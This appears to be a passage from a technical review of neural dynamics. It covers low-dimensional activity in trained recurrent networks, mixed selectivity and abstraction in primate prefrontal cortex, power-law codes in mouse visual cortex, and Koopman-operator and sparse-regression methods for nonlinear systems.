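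Hazelden and colleagues trained 500 networks, with initial $g$ between 0 and 3, to remember a position on a circle through a delay and then report it. Most ended with a ring of fixed points in the leading principal components, whatever their initial $g$. One network with $g = 2.33$ needed about 40 components to cover 95 per cent of its variance before training, and far fewer afterwards. But the networks that started with stronger connections ended with higher-dimensional activity. They also learned faster, which the researchers attribute to the higher rank of $\mathcal{K}$ at the start.

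The bottleneck explains why each correction is low-dimensional, but it doesn't fully explain how a few corrections can remove 40 dimensions of chaos. The rank-one network offers a possible explanation, since a single strong pattern saturated its units and raised the threshold for chaos from 1 to 1.65. If Hazelden and colleagues are right that the collapse comes from the network's structure as well as the task, some of the compression would happen whether or not the task required it, which would weaken the argument for low-dimensional explanation.

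### When training expands activity

Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient-based learning drives robust representations in recurrent neural networks*, studied a task in which compression and expansion can both help. A network of 200 units received an input for one time step, ran without input for nine more, and then had to assign the input to one of two classes through a linear readout. The inputs came from random clusters, each with a random class label. Some networks started at the edge of chaos and others well inside the chaotic regime.

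When the clusters spread over all 200 dimensions, a weighted sum could already separate the classes, and both kinds of network learned to compress the activity by the time of the readout. The networks that started at the edge of chaos became stable and held each answer at a fixed point. The strongly chaotic networks stayed chaotic but still classified perfectly. Their classes were well separated at the readout and mixed again afterwards. These networks also relearned more quickly when the data changed.

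The results differed when 60 clusters lay on a plane, where no straight line separates the classes. The strongly chaotic networks expanded the activity for about seven steps, compressed it before the readout, and reached nearly perfect accuracy. Edge-of-chaos networks expanded it less and were less accurate. When the input reached only two units, the edge-of-chaos networks had a median accuracy of about 75 per cent, while the chaotic ones solved the task with no clear compression phase. Compression also depended on the training procedure, and lower learning rates weakened both expansion and compression.

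Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, varied the effect of training with a single parameter, $\gamma$. They divide the readout by $\gamma$, so a larger value forces the activity to align more closely with the readout weights, and training has to restructure the recurrent connections more. Near $\gamma = 0$ the network is a reservoir. In a large network trained by gradient descent with a little noise, the average correlation $C$ between the firing rates at two moments minimises

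$$S(C) = S_{\text{random}}(C) + \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(C^{-1}C_y\right),$$

where $C_y$ is the same correlation for the target output. The first term, taken alone, gives the mean-field theory of the random network. The second is large when the activity has little power in the temporal patterns that the target contains. Mean-field theory can thus describe a class of trained networks, although Clark and colleagues could solve the equations only for simple tasks.

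One such task was to produce a single cycle of a two-dimensional sine wave without input, starting from $g>1$. Networks at every $\gamma$ learned the cycle. When they ran beyond the trained cycle, those with small $\gamma$ were chaotic, while those above a critical value continued the oscillation as a limit cycle. As $\gamma$ increased, the participation ratio first rose, because the activity at intermediate values contained both the chaos and the oscillation, and then fell towards 2. More restructuring can therefore increase the dimension of activity until the learned pattern suppresses the chaos.

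### A small subspace in a full matrix

To find out which connections a network with low-dimensional activity depends on, Krause and colleagues rebuilt the weight matrices of their trained networks from the components with the most variance. One network, which had learned to integrate one of two noisy inputs depending on a context signal, needed 88 of its 100 components to keep its error within four times the original. Performance also rose and fell as they added components. With 60 components, the network made both choices correctly in one context, but with 61 it made the same choice in both cases.

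They then looked for "operative dimensions", the directions whose removal from the weight matrix most changes the network's next step at states it visits during the task. Removing a direction $a$ of length 1 replaces $W$ by $W - a(a^\top W)$. The integrating network worked as before with 15 such directions from the outputs of the matrix, but needed 27 when they came from its inputs. A network that generated sine waves needed 29 output directions or 41 input directions.

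At a state with firing rates $r$, removing the direction $a$ changes the next step in proportion to $|a^\top W r|$. The change is largest when $a$ is parallel to the recurrent input $Wr$ and zero when the two are at right angles. Over many states, the output-side operative dimensions are therefore the principal directions of the recurrent input. Their number must grow with the dimension of the activity, as Krause and colleagues found when they trained networks to produce up to five sine waves at once. Operative dimensions identify the part of the connectivity that a network uses, but they can't establish that the task requires that part.

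A different method gives a much lower dimension for a similar context-dependent task. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, trained networks without limiting their rank and then fitted new low-rank networks to the trajectories. A fitted network of rank one reproduced the activity and performed the task when connected to the original readout. Its five axes were two for the stimuli, two for the context signals and one for the accumulated evidence. It also predicted that two populations of units select the relevant stimulus, and silencing those units in the original network confirmed the mechanism. This supports the low-dimensional explanation better than a plot of the leading components does, because the fitted network predicted the effect of an intervention on the original network after being fitted only to its trajectories.

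### When the largest components miss the output

The last step of the argument assumes that the directions with the most variance do the computing. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, showed that this depends on the size of the readout weights. The output can be written as

$$z = w^\top x = \rho\,|w|\,|x|,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the readout weights $w$ and the state $x$. The target fixes $z$, and the need to withstand noise keeps $|x|$ from becoming small. If $|x|$ is 10 and the output is 1, readout weights of length 0.2 require a correlation of 0.5, but weights of length 10 require only 0.01. In the first case the output lies along the main directions of activity, and the dynamics are "aligned". In the second, "oblique" case, the activity along most of the leading components need not resemble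 the output.

Two networks were trained to produce either clockwise or anticlockwise rotation on command. In the aligned network, the first two principal components reconstructed the output almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$). In the oblique network, they reconstructed almost none of it ($R^2 = 0.005$), and a good fit required eight components. The dimension of the activity hardly differed, with four components accounting for 90 per cent of the variance in the aligned network and five in the oblique one. In the oblique network's first two components, the trajectories for the two commands rotated in the same direction, so a plot of those components would be misleading.

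Across five tasks, the initial size of the readout weights determined which kind of dynamics a network developed. Oblique networks also differed more from one another and better resisted disturbances along the output direction, because they had learned a negative feedback loop. As in the FORCE-trained networks, the low-variance directions help keep the output stable, but here they also carry most of the output.

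### Several solutions to one task

Networks trained on the same task may work differently, even where their activity is low-dimensional. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) reports that networks trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs developed different arrangements of fixed points, whereas all those trained to oscillate used a limit cycle. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks behaved in qualitatively different ways on inputs beyond their training range, but used only a few underlying mechanisms. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures for the same task and loss, and recommends repeating the analysis over many training runs.

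These studies sample only the solutions that training finds. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* searched for others by penalising each new network when its activity could be linearly predicted from that of earlier networks. Across all the tasks, including the evidence accumulation described earlier, the resulting networks had no fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds and tended to hold information in subspaces that changed over time. Standard training therefore favours simple solutions.

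Some differences between networks don't affect their activity. In a low-rank network, the part of $n$ at right angles to $m$ and to the input patterns has no effect on the dynamics. When Valente and colleagues fitted a rank-one network to another whose weights they knew, the fitted and known weights had a correlation of 0.57, which rose to 0.99 after they removed this part. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) reports that further learning can distinguish networks with different connections but the same function.

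### What the task demands and what the network uses

The dimension a task requires is the smallest number of dimensions with which any network can perform it at a given accuracy and noise level. It can be estimated by limiting the rank of a network's weights and retraining. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) did this with networks of 128 units in which pooled activity scales down each unit's response. With limits of 8, 16, 24 or 32, the trained weights had an effective rank of about 4 for an integration task and 2 for a task of remembering eye-movement targets. Without a limit, networks of the same type with 256 units had an effective rank of 35 to 38 on the integration task, and the comparison networks exceeded 240. Since a rank of about 4 was enough for the task, most of the rank in the unlimited networks came from the architecture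 and training.

If even one network learns a task under a limit, the task requires no more than that limit allows. Failure is weaker evidence that the task requires more, because training may have missed a solution, as it often did for the minimal networks of Tamura and Tanaka.

Some tasks need more dimensions as they get harder. Valente and colleagues trained networks to report the stimulus, either −1 or 1, that came $K$ places back in a sequence. They argue that this needs a rank of at least $K$, and the rank their method found grew linearly with $K$. Without noise, one variable could store the whole sequence if each stimulus $u$ changed it from $x$ to $(x+u)/2$. But reading the tenth stimulus back would mean distinguishing values only 0.002 apart, which even a little noise would prevent. The number of dimensions needed therefore depends on the noise as well as the task.

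One can test whether a particular network needs a dimension by holding the activity along that direction at its average value while the network runs, and measuring the error. If the error does not change, the network's activity occupies the dimension but the network does not need it. If the error rises, the network depends on the dimension, but the task may not require it. Retraining a network without the dimension tests this second point, because if the retrained network succeeds, the task can be done without it. Counting principal components shows neither whether the network depends on a dimension nor whether the task requires it.

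Clark and colleagues ran a related test on networks of 1,024 units that turned simple inputs into the recorded activity of eight muscles during a monkey's 27 reaching movements. Networks with different $\gamma$ all produced accurate output, although their participation ratios differed. Most eigenvalues of their weight matrices lay in a random disc, and a few lay outside it. Removing a single eigenvalue from the disc barely changed the error, whereas removing an outlier, especially one that produces oscillations, raised it substantially. They removed only one eigenvalue at a time, so the test does not show that the network would still work without the whole disc.

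## Mixed selectivity and high-dimensional neural codes

A network trained on one task can often solve it with a few dimensions. An animal has to handle many tasks, including new ones, and extra dimensions can help because they let a readout distinguish combinations of variables that a low-dimensional code merges. Neuroscientists have studied this benefit mainly in the prefrontal cortex, a frontal brain region that helps animals follow rules. Many of its neurons respond to mixtures of task variables.

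### Sixteen ways to divide four conditions

A neuron has pure selectivity if its firing rate depends on only one task variable. It has linear mixed selectivity if the rate is a weighted sum of several variables, and nonlinear mixed selectivity if the rate depends on them in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce.

Suppose an animal sees a shape that is red or blue ($a = 0$ or 1) and round or square ($b = 0$ or 1). One neuron fires at rate $a$ and another at rate $b$, so the four conditions form the corners of a square in the plane of the two rates. A linear readout outputs yes if its weighted sum of the rates exceeds a threshold. It can produce 14 of the $2^4 = 16$ ways to divide the four conditions into yes and no. The other two group opposite corners together. One of them, "exclusive or" (XOR), is yes for blue circles and red squares and no for the rest.

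It fails because, for any choice of weights, the weighted sum $z$ obeys

$$z(0,0) + z(1,1) = z(1,0) + z(0,1).$$

If both values on the right were above the threshold and both on the left below it, the two sides could not be equal. Neurons with linear mixed selectivity obey the same equation, so even a thousand of them would leave the four conditions in a plane, and the readout could still divide them in only 14 ways.

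Adding one neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity, which fires only for blue squares, at rate $ab$, lets the readout compute XOR. The sum $a + b - 2ab$ is 1 for blue circles and red squares and 0 for the other two conditions, so a threshold of ½ separates them. The four conditions are now the corners of a tetrahedron, and the readout can produce all 16 divisions because its three weights and its threshold are four adjustable numbers, enough to set the answer for each condition separately.

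Pure selectivity quickly becomes more limiting as variables are added. With three binary variables, a linear readout can produce 104 of the 256 possible divisions of the conditions into two classes. With four variables it can produce 1,882 of 65,536, and with five only about one in 45,000. The core of Fusi, Miller and Rigotti's (2016) case for mixed selectivity is that a linear readout of highly specialised neurons cannot generate many of the responses that depend on several variables at once.

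The same limit applies inside a recurrent network, because each unit acts as a readout of the others. Suppose a network holds one of two rules in memory and must switch to the other when it receives an error signal. The next rule is the XOR of the current rule and the signal, so units that respond to these two variables separately cannot compute it in one step. In *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics*, Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues (2010) built networks for rule-based tasks of this kind and found that the networks depended on diverse responses.

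### Counting divisions in the prefrontal cortex

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this advantage in the activity of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw two pictures in turn, each followed by a delay, and had to remember the pictures and their order. In some blocks of trials it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first, and in others it picked out the two pictures in order from an array. With 12 possible sequences and two kinds of test, there were 24 conditions and $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, ways to assign them to two classes.

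Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these divisions a linear readout could produce reliably and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimension, so the maximum is 24. The recorded activity came close to this maximum when the readout had enough neurons, whereas a simulated population with only pure selectivity stayed well below it.

When the monkeys recalled the sequence wrongly, a readout could still identify the pictures they had seen, but the dimension was lower than on correct trials. This drop came from the nonlinear part of the neurons' mixed selectivity. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) reports a similar effect in mice that had to combine two cues to decide which way to turn. In the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, the information per cell about the XOR of the cues was 86 per cent lower on error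 trials than on correct trials with the same cues.

Neither study changed the dimension experimentally, so the drop may accompany errors without causing them. Noise could also produce the drop. Suppose the neuron for blue squares responds with strength 0.1 instead of 1. The readout must then multiply its rate by 20, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the rate becomes noise with a standard deviation of 2 in the sum, which differs by only 1 between the two answers. Using a hundred such neurons with independent noise would reduce the standard deviation to 0.2. If the nonlinear part of the responses is weaker than the linear part, a general rise in noise, perhaps from inattention, would hide the nonlinear part first and leave the pictures themselves decodable.

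### Generalising to a new condition

A code that lets a readout divide the conditions in every possible way can generalise poorly. Suppose a readout learns to tell blue from red using only circles. If the activity patterns for the four combinations of colour and shape lie at the corners of a square, the direction from red to blue is the same for both shapes, so the readout also works for squares. If each combination has an unrelated random pattern, the readout performs at chance on squares, even though another readout trained on all four combinations could separate blue from red perfectly.

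Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call a variable "abstract" if a readout trained on some conditions can decode it in others. They also showed that a code can be high-dimensional and still have this property. Take the square formed by the four colour-shape conditions, and let the third neuron respond to blue squares with strength $h$, which lifts one corner out of the plane. A readout of colour generalises perfectly between the shapes as long as $h$ is below 1. XOR becomes possible as soon as $h$ is above zero, but at $h = ½$ the gap between its two groups is only 0.24, compared with 1 for colour, so only a readout with little noise can separate them.

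Bernardi and colleagues trained monkeys to respond to four pictures. Each picture indicated whether the monkey should release a button or keep holding it, and whether a correct response would bring a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, all four meanings changed at once without warning. After seeing one or two pictures with changed meanings, the monkeys usually responded correctly to the rest, so they had apparently learned that there were two contexts. Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways.

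The recordings covered 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Bernardi and colleagues measured flexibility as the average accuracy of readouts for the 35 splits. They call this the shattering dimensionality, although it is an accuracy and not a count. Just before a picture appeared, it was 0.70 to 0.75 in the three areas, compared with 0.5 for chance. At the same time, the context and the previous trial's reward were abstract in all three. Simulated data with the conditions at the corners of a perfect box, matched to the recordings for generalisation, always had a lower average accuracy than the real neurons. The recorded geometry was therefore closer to the distorted square.

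A variable can be decodable from neural activity without being represented abstractly. After the picture appeared, a readout could decode the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 0.9 accuracy, but it generalised to new conditions only at chance level.

Bernardi and colleagues also report that abstraction, unlike ordinary decoding, fell on error trials, but the evidence for this contrast is weak. Generalisation for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the prefrontal areas, while ordinary decoding fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas. The decoding drops are nearly as large in the prefrontal areas but much more uncertain, with standard deviations around 0.1, so the data do not establish that the two measures behaved differently.

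Abstract codes also occur in people. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) found them in the hippocampus of patients who had learned to make inferences in a task with hidden contexts. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) found that, as patients chased prey in a video game, some hippocampal neurons had mixed selectivity for the positions of the player, the prey and a predator.

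Artificial networks can have the same combination of properties. Bernardi and colleagues trained a feedforward network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Of the 35 ways to split the digits into two equal groups, only these two became abstract, but readouts could decode nearly all the others, which the task did not require, with an average accuracy of 0.96.

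### How learning changes the code

Learning can move the prefrontal cortex from a flexible code towards a simpler one. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons from two monkeys, starting with the first session of a new task. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and the XOR of the two predicted whether they would get a reward. They only had to keep looking at the screen.

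Early on, the neurons' selectivity was indistinguishable from random mixing, and readouts could decode colour, shape and their XOR. By the last of four learning stages, colour and shape had become harder to decode, while XOR was as easy as before. Average decoding accuracy over all 35 splits had dropped, and the first principal component's share of the variance had risen from 47 to 58 per cent.

The neurons had moved towards responding only to the XOR of colour and shape. A neuron that responds only to XOR has nonlinear mixed selectivity by the earlier definition. If every neuron did so, the population would have only two distinct responses to the four conditions, and the code would have one dimension. Nonlinear mixing raises the dimension only if different neurons mix the variables differently.

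When Wójcik and colleagues introduced two new colours that followed the same rule, the code again became simpler. The correlation between neurons' context preferences under the old colours and under the new ones rose from −0.15 at the start to 0.37 at the end, so the monkeys' prefrontal cortex came to use a partly shared code for both pairs.

This seems to conflict with the nearly maximal dimension that Rigotti and colleagues found in trained monkeys. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference, because their monkeys faced the whole task from the first day and the width of the shapes never mattered. Other experiments teach a task in pieces or make the same information relevant in some blocks and irrelevant in others, which may encourage the brain to keep it. The tasks also differed in that the monkeys needed both pictures, their order and the kind of test in the picture-memory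 task, while a single yes or no was enough in the colour-shape task.

The code can also change within a trial. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), prefrontal neurons first represented two numbers in detail, along with their order. The decision about whether the numbers matched then appeared in a low-dimensional form that generalised to new pairs.

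### The variance of 2,800 images

Tasks with a few dozen conditions can reveal at most a few dozen dimensions. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) avoided this limit in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* by showing awake mice 2,800 natural images while recording about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex. They showed each image twice, found the principal components from the first set of responses, and counted only the variance that recurred in the second, which removes most of the noise.

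The variance of the $n$th component was proportional to $1/n$. If this rule held for all 2,800 components, the first ten would carry about a third of the variance, but reaching 90 per cent would take about 1,200. The rule persisted after Stringer and colleagues removed the correlations between pixels, so it did not come from the statistics of the images.

They explain the exponent by smoothness, meaning that a small change in the image should cause only a small change in the response. Take a stimulus with one feature, an angle $\theta$, and suppose that component $n$ varies as $n^{-\alpha/2}\cos n\theta$, so that its variance falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. Its sensitivity to a change of angle is proportional to $n \cdot n^{-\alpha/2}$, and the squared sensitivities of all the components add up to a multiple of

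$$\sum_n n^{2-\alpha},$$

which is finite only if $\alpha$ exceeds 3. For a smaller $\alpha$, the fine components would dominate, and a tiny change in the angle could alter the response completely. If the stimuli vary in $d$ features, the $n$th component goes through about $n^{1/d}$ cycles along each feature, and the condition becomes

$$\alpha > 1 + \frac{2}{d}.$$

Natural images vary in many ways, so the lower limit on the exponent is close to 1, the value Stringer and colleagues measured. The code is therefore about as high-dimensional as a smooth code can be. The theory also predicts a steeper decay for simpler sets of images, with an exponent above 1.25 for images that vary in eight ways and above 3 for images that vary in one. The mice's responses to such images did decay more steeply.

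Other recordings broadly support the power law. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent near 1 in macaques, though from only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) argues for power laws in people too, against the view that later stages of vision compress images into a few dimensions. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* reanalyzed the mouse data with methods designed for recordings with more neurons than trials. It found two exponents instead of one, and the variance of the later components fell faster than $1/n$, so the leading components carry more of the variance than Stringer and colleagues estimated.

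Curvature can make a count of principal components overstate the dimensionality of the data, as it did for the closed loop described earlier. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) used an estimator that allows for curvature and still found about 150 dimensions in the mouse responses, so the responses do not lie on a curved surface with only a few dimensions.

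### The dimension of a code and the dimension of dynamics

All these studies measure the dimensionality of a set of responses, with one point for each condition or image. The dynamics that produce the responses can be much simpler. Suppose 10,000 units have no recurrent connections and obey $dx/dt = -x + \text{input}$, and each image supplies a different input pattern. For each image, the network settles at a single stable fixed point where every eigenvalue is −1. The fixed points for 2,800 images can still span 2,799 dimensions.

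Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's network fluctuated chaotically around a single average pattern, so averaging its responses over trials would show a one-dimensional code and miss the chaos. Most of the studies that compare responses across conditions average similarly, so they provide little evidence about the dynamics within a trial.

In *Low-dimensional dynamics for working memory and time encoding*, the study of four monkey experiments mentioned in the section on reservoirs, Cueva, Saez and colleagues (2020) examined the dynamics by following the state through time within a condition. They counted the dimensions that the activity had covered up to each moment of a delay. In all the data sets, this number rose quickly for about 500 milliseconds and then levelled off or grew very slowly. In a random network stabilised by Laje and Buonomano's method, it rose steadily throughout.

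After the first half second, the neurons' activity consisted mostly of ramps, which are firing rates that rise or fall linearly with time. If every neuron ramps, the state moves along a line, which adds only one dimension however long the delay lasts. When Cueva and colleagues subtracted each neuron's ramp, a decoder could no longer estimate how much time had passed, though it still could after the same subtraction in the stabilised random network.

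Ramps also help a readout to generalise over time. Readouts were trained at a few moments of the delay to report whether a reward was coming, then tested at other moments. They were nearly 100 per cent correct in three brain areas but close to chance in the stabilised random network. In the brain areas, the direction that separates two memories does not change over time, so time and the remembered item play the roles of colour and shape in the square. Activity in the random network moves in new directions at every moment, which corresponds to the code with an unrelated pattern for each condition.

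The results of Rigotti and Cueva and their colleagues are therefore compatible, even though both include prefrontal recordings. A population can separate 24 conditions in nearly every possible way while its state moves along a short, almost straight path in each condition. Fixed points and slow directions could explain how such a population keeps a memory, but not why the 24 memories are arranged as they are. The arrangement depends on the inputs and on how neurons combine them.

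### Is the brain simple, or only the task?

A low measured dimension of neural activity may reflect the experiment more than the brain. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) compiles 20 experiments in animals from insects to monkeys. In almost all of them, a few dimensions captured most of the variance in trial-averaged activity. One data set had 993 neurons and 12 dimensions.

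Gao and colleagues proved an upper bound that depends on the task. If a movement lasts for a time $T$ and the activity needs a time $\tau$ to change appreciably, the average trajectory can turn into only so many new directions, at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{T}{\tau}.$$

For a reach of 600 milliseconds and a $\tau$ of 100 milliseconds, the bound is about 5, whether the experimenter records 50 neurons or 50,000. Each further task variable, such as the direction of the reach, multiplies the bound by roughly the number of steps in its range that are large enough to change the activity appreciably. Gao and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists need more complex tasks as well as more neurons to find higher-dimensional activity. Their theory also supports past work that recorded few neurons, because if trajectories point in random directions relative to individual neurons, the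 number of neurons needed for an accurate picture grows only with the logarithm of the bound.

The bound depends on both the task and the brain, which sets $\tau$. Surya Ganguli, a theorist and co-author of the study, says in the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* that dimension reflects both the complexity of the task and how the brain encodes it. The comparison by Cueva and colleagues partly separates these factors. The stabilised random network covered far more dimensions than the recorded neurons in delays of similar length, so short delays alone cannot explain the neurons' low dimension.

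The reanalysis of the mouse data shows the effect of the stimuli more directly. In the same neurons and animals, responses to a random 32 of the 2,800 images had a dimension of about 15, compared with 150 for the full set. Some of this drop is unavoidable because 32 points can span at most 31 dimensions. An experimenter who had shown only those 32 images might have reported that visual cortex was moderately low-dimensional.

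Without averaging over trials, the dimension may have no such ceiling. Manley, Demas and colleagues, in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex and found that the dimension kept growing with the number of neurons. This is consistent with the bound of Gao and colleagues, which applies to activity averaged over repetitions of a controlled task. About half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions correlated with the animals' behaviour, and the rest had no obvious relation to behaviour or sensation. A model with 16 variables might therefore describe how cortical activity relates to the mouse's behaviour but leave out about half of the variance. We cannot tell from recordings alone whether the other half matters to the animal.

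## Koopman operators and sparse equations for nonlinear dynamics

The explanations so far have tried to describe a network's activity with as few variables as possible, using linear approximations that hold only near a fixed point. Applied mathematicians have two other ways to simplify nonlinear dynamics. Koopman operator methods add variables until a single linear rule covers the whole state space. Sparse identification keeps a few variables and searches for the shortest nonlinear equations that fit. Both methods can work from recorded activity alone, so neuroscientists can use them on circuits whose connections are unknown.

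### Linear in more variables

Suppose that a system moves from state $x$ to state $F(x)$ in one step. In 1931 Bernard Koopman proposed following functions of the state, which researchers now call observables, instead of the state itself. The Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$ turns a function $g$ into the function that gives its value one step later:

$$(\mathcal{K}g)(x) = g(F(x)).$$

This operator is linear even if $F$ is not, because adding two functions and then moving one step ahead gives the same result as moving each ahead and then adding them. However, it acts on functions of the state, which form an infinite-dimensional space.

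Some systems need only a few functions. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, work through this example:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = \mu x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \lambda\,(x_2 - x_1^2).$$

The only nonlinear term is $x_1^2$, so they make it a third variable. By the chain rule, its rate of change is $2x_1 \cdot \mu x_1 = 2\mu x_1^2$, which is linear in the new variable. Writing $x_3$ for $x_1^2$ gives three linear equations:

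$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = \mu x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \lambda x_2 - \lambda x_3, \qquad \frac{dx_3}{dt} = 2\mu x_3.$$

They are exact for every state.

The matrix of their coefficients yields eigenfunctions, which are functions of the state that grow or shrink at a constant rate. One is $x_1$, with rate $\mu$. Another is $x_2 - b\,x_1^2$, with rate $\lambda$, where $b = \lambda/(\lambda - 2\mu)$. If $\mu = -0.05$ and $\lambda = -1$, then $b = 1.11$ and the second eigenfunction decays 20 times faster than the first. The state moves quickly to the curve $x_2 = 1.11\,x_1^2$, then slowly along it to the origin. From the starting point (1, 0), $x_2$ is 0.67 after five time units. The usual linearisation at the origin drops the squared term and predicts that $x_2$ stays at zero.

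Adding variables usually doesn't end so soon. In the system $dx/dt = x - x^3$, the new variable $x^3$ changes at the rate $3x^3 - 3x^5$, so we also have to add $x^5$, then $x^7$, and so on without end.

### Estimating the operator from data

When the equations are unknown, researchers estimate the matrix by regression. In dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), they store recorded states as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the states one step later as the columns of $X'$, then find the matrix $A$ that minimises the squared difference between $X'$ and $AX$. The eigenvalues of $A$ give frequencies and growth rates, and its eigenvectors give the patterns that oscillate or decay. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes how fluid dynamicists have used DMD to extract the oscillations of a jet from snapshots of the flow.

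Extended DMD applies the same regression to a list of functions of the state, called a dictionary. For the example above, a dictionary of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1^2$ gives an exact answer from clean and varied data. With only $x_1$ and $x_2$, the regression fits a straight line to the squared term, and the slope depends on which states the experimenter recorded. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues described the choice of dictionary as an open problem.

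### Seven terms out of 168

Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy, keeps the equations nonlinear. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, start from the observation that the equations of many physical systems have only a few terms. They record the states and their rates of change, build a library of candidate terms, and proceed as follows:

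1. Fit each rate of change as a weighted sum of all the candidates, by least squares.
2. Set every coefficient below a chosen threshold to zero.
3. Fit again with the remaining terms, and repeat until the list stops changing.

They tested this on the Lorenz system with a library of polynomials up to fifth order. That gives 56 candidate terms for each of the three equations, or 168 coefficients, of which seven should be nonzero. The method picked out those seven and estimated their values to within 0.03 per cent. It still found the right terms when they added strong noise to the rates of change. Like the networks trained on this system with FORCE, the recovered model soon departs from the true trajectory but has nearly the same attractor. *Interface Fluctuations in a Turbulent Binary Fluid using Data-Driven Methods* (2026) reports the same outcome for a newer version of the algorithm.

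A harder test was the flow of a fluid past a cylinder, simulated with 292,500 variables. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz first reduced the flow to three coordinates: $x$ and $y$ for the oscillating wake, and $z$ for a slow shift in the average flow. SINDy then recovered equations with the correct quadratic terms, such as $xz$. When they left out the data from before the flow settled, SINDy returned cubic terms instead. Once the flow has settled, $z$ stays close to $x^2 + y^2$, so $xz$ and $x(x^2+y^2)$ have nearly the same value and are indistinguishable in the data.

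The method therefore needs good coordinates, and only a few of them. For 1,000 units, a library of polynomials up to third order has about 168 million candidate terms per equation. The method also needs good estimates of the rates of change. If each recorded state has an error of 0.01 and the samples are 0.001 time units apart, estimating rates from the differences between consecutive samples gives an error of about 14. Smoothing reduces this error, and Brunton, Proctor and Kutz recommend it.

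Random networks violate the sparsity assumption. If the library included $\tanh(x_j)$ for every unit, the fit might recover the equations of the rate network, but a perfect fit would only return the weight matrix. Each equation would have about as many terms as there are units, and because the weights vary continuously through zero, no threshold separates the important ones from the rest.

### Why a linear model merges memories

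Linear models with finitely many variables have trouble with networks that have several fixed points. Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, constructed systems with any finite number of isolated fixed points that a linear model can reproduce using a finite set of functions that includes the state. This disproves the claim by Brunton, Brunton and colleagues that no such model exists for a system with more than one isolated fixed point. In the counterexamples, however, some trajectories run off to infinity, which cannot happen in a rate network with bounded input.

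*Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* (Liu, Ozay and Sontag, 2023) gives conditions under which the limit holds. If all trajectories stay bounded and there are at least two, but only countably many, limit sets, then any continuous functions that evolve by a finite-dimensional linear rule must take the same values on all of those sets.

The system $dx/dt = x - x^3$ shows why. It has stable fixed points at 1 and −1 and an unstable one at 0. A continuous function has almost the same value at two states just to the right and left of 0. Under a linear rule, the difference between two bounded trajectories cannot exceed a fixed multiple of its starting size, so the function's values must stay almost the same as one state approaches 1 and the other −1. Since the starting states can be arbitrarily close together, the function must have the same value at 1 and −1.

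The same applies to the three-bit memory network of Sussillo and Barak. Its eight memories have boundaries between them, and states on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close. An exact finite linear model with continuous variables would therefore give neighbouring memories identical values, so it could not represent which memory the network is storing. More data does not help. Liu and colleagues proved that, with dense enough sampling, a perfect fit rules out every continuous function that distinguishes the final states.

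Discontinuous functions avoid the problem. For $dx/dt = x - x^3$, the function $y = x^{-2} - 1$ obeys $dy/dt = -2y$ exactly but equals 0 at both stable points. The sign of $x$ never changes along a trajectory, so it obeys a trivial linear rule, and $y$ and the sign together determine $x$. In a network with many units, it is hard to find where the sign changes. The reciprocal of $y$ helps because it grows exponentially at rate 2 and is zero exactly at the boundary, $x = 0$. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2025) uses eigenfunctions to locate such boundaries.

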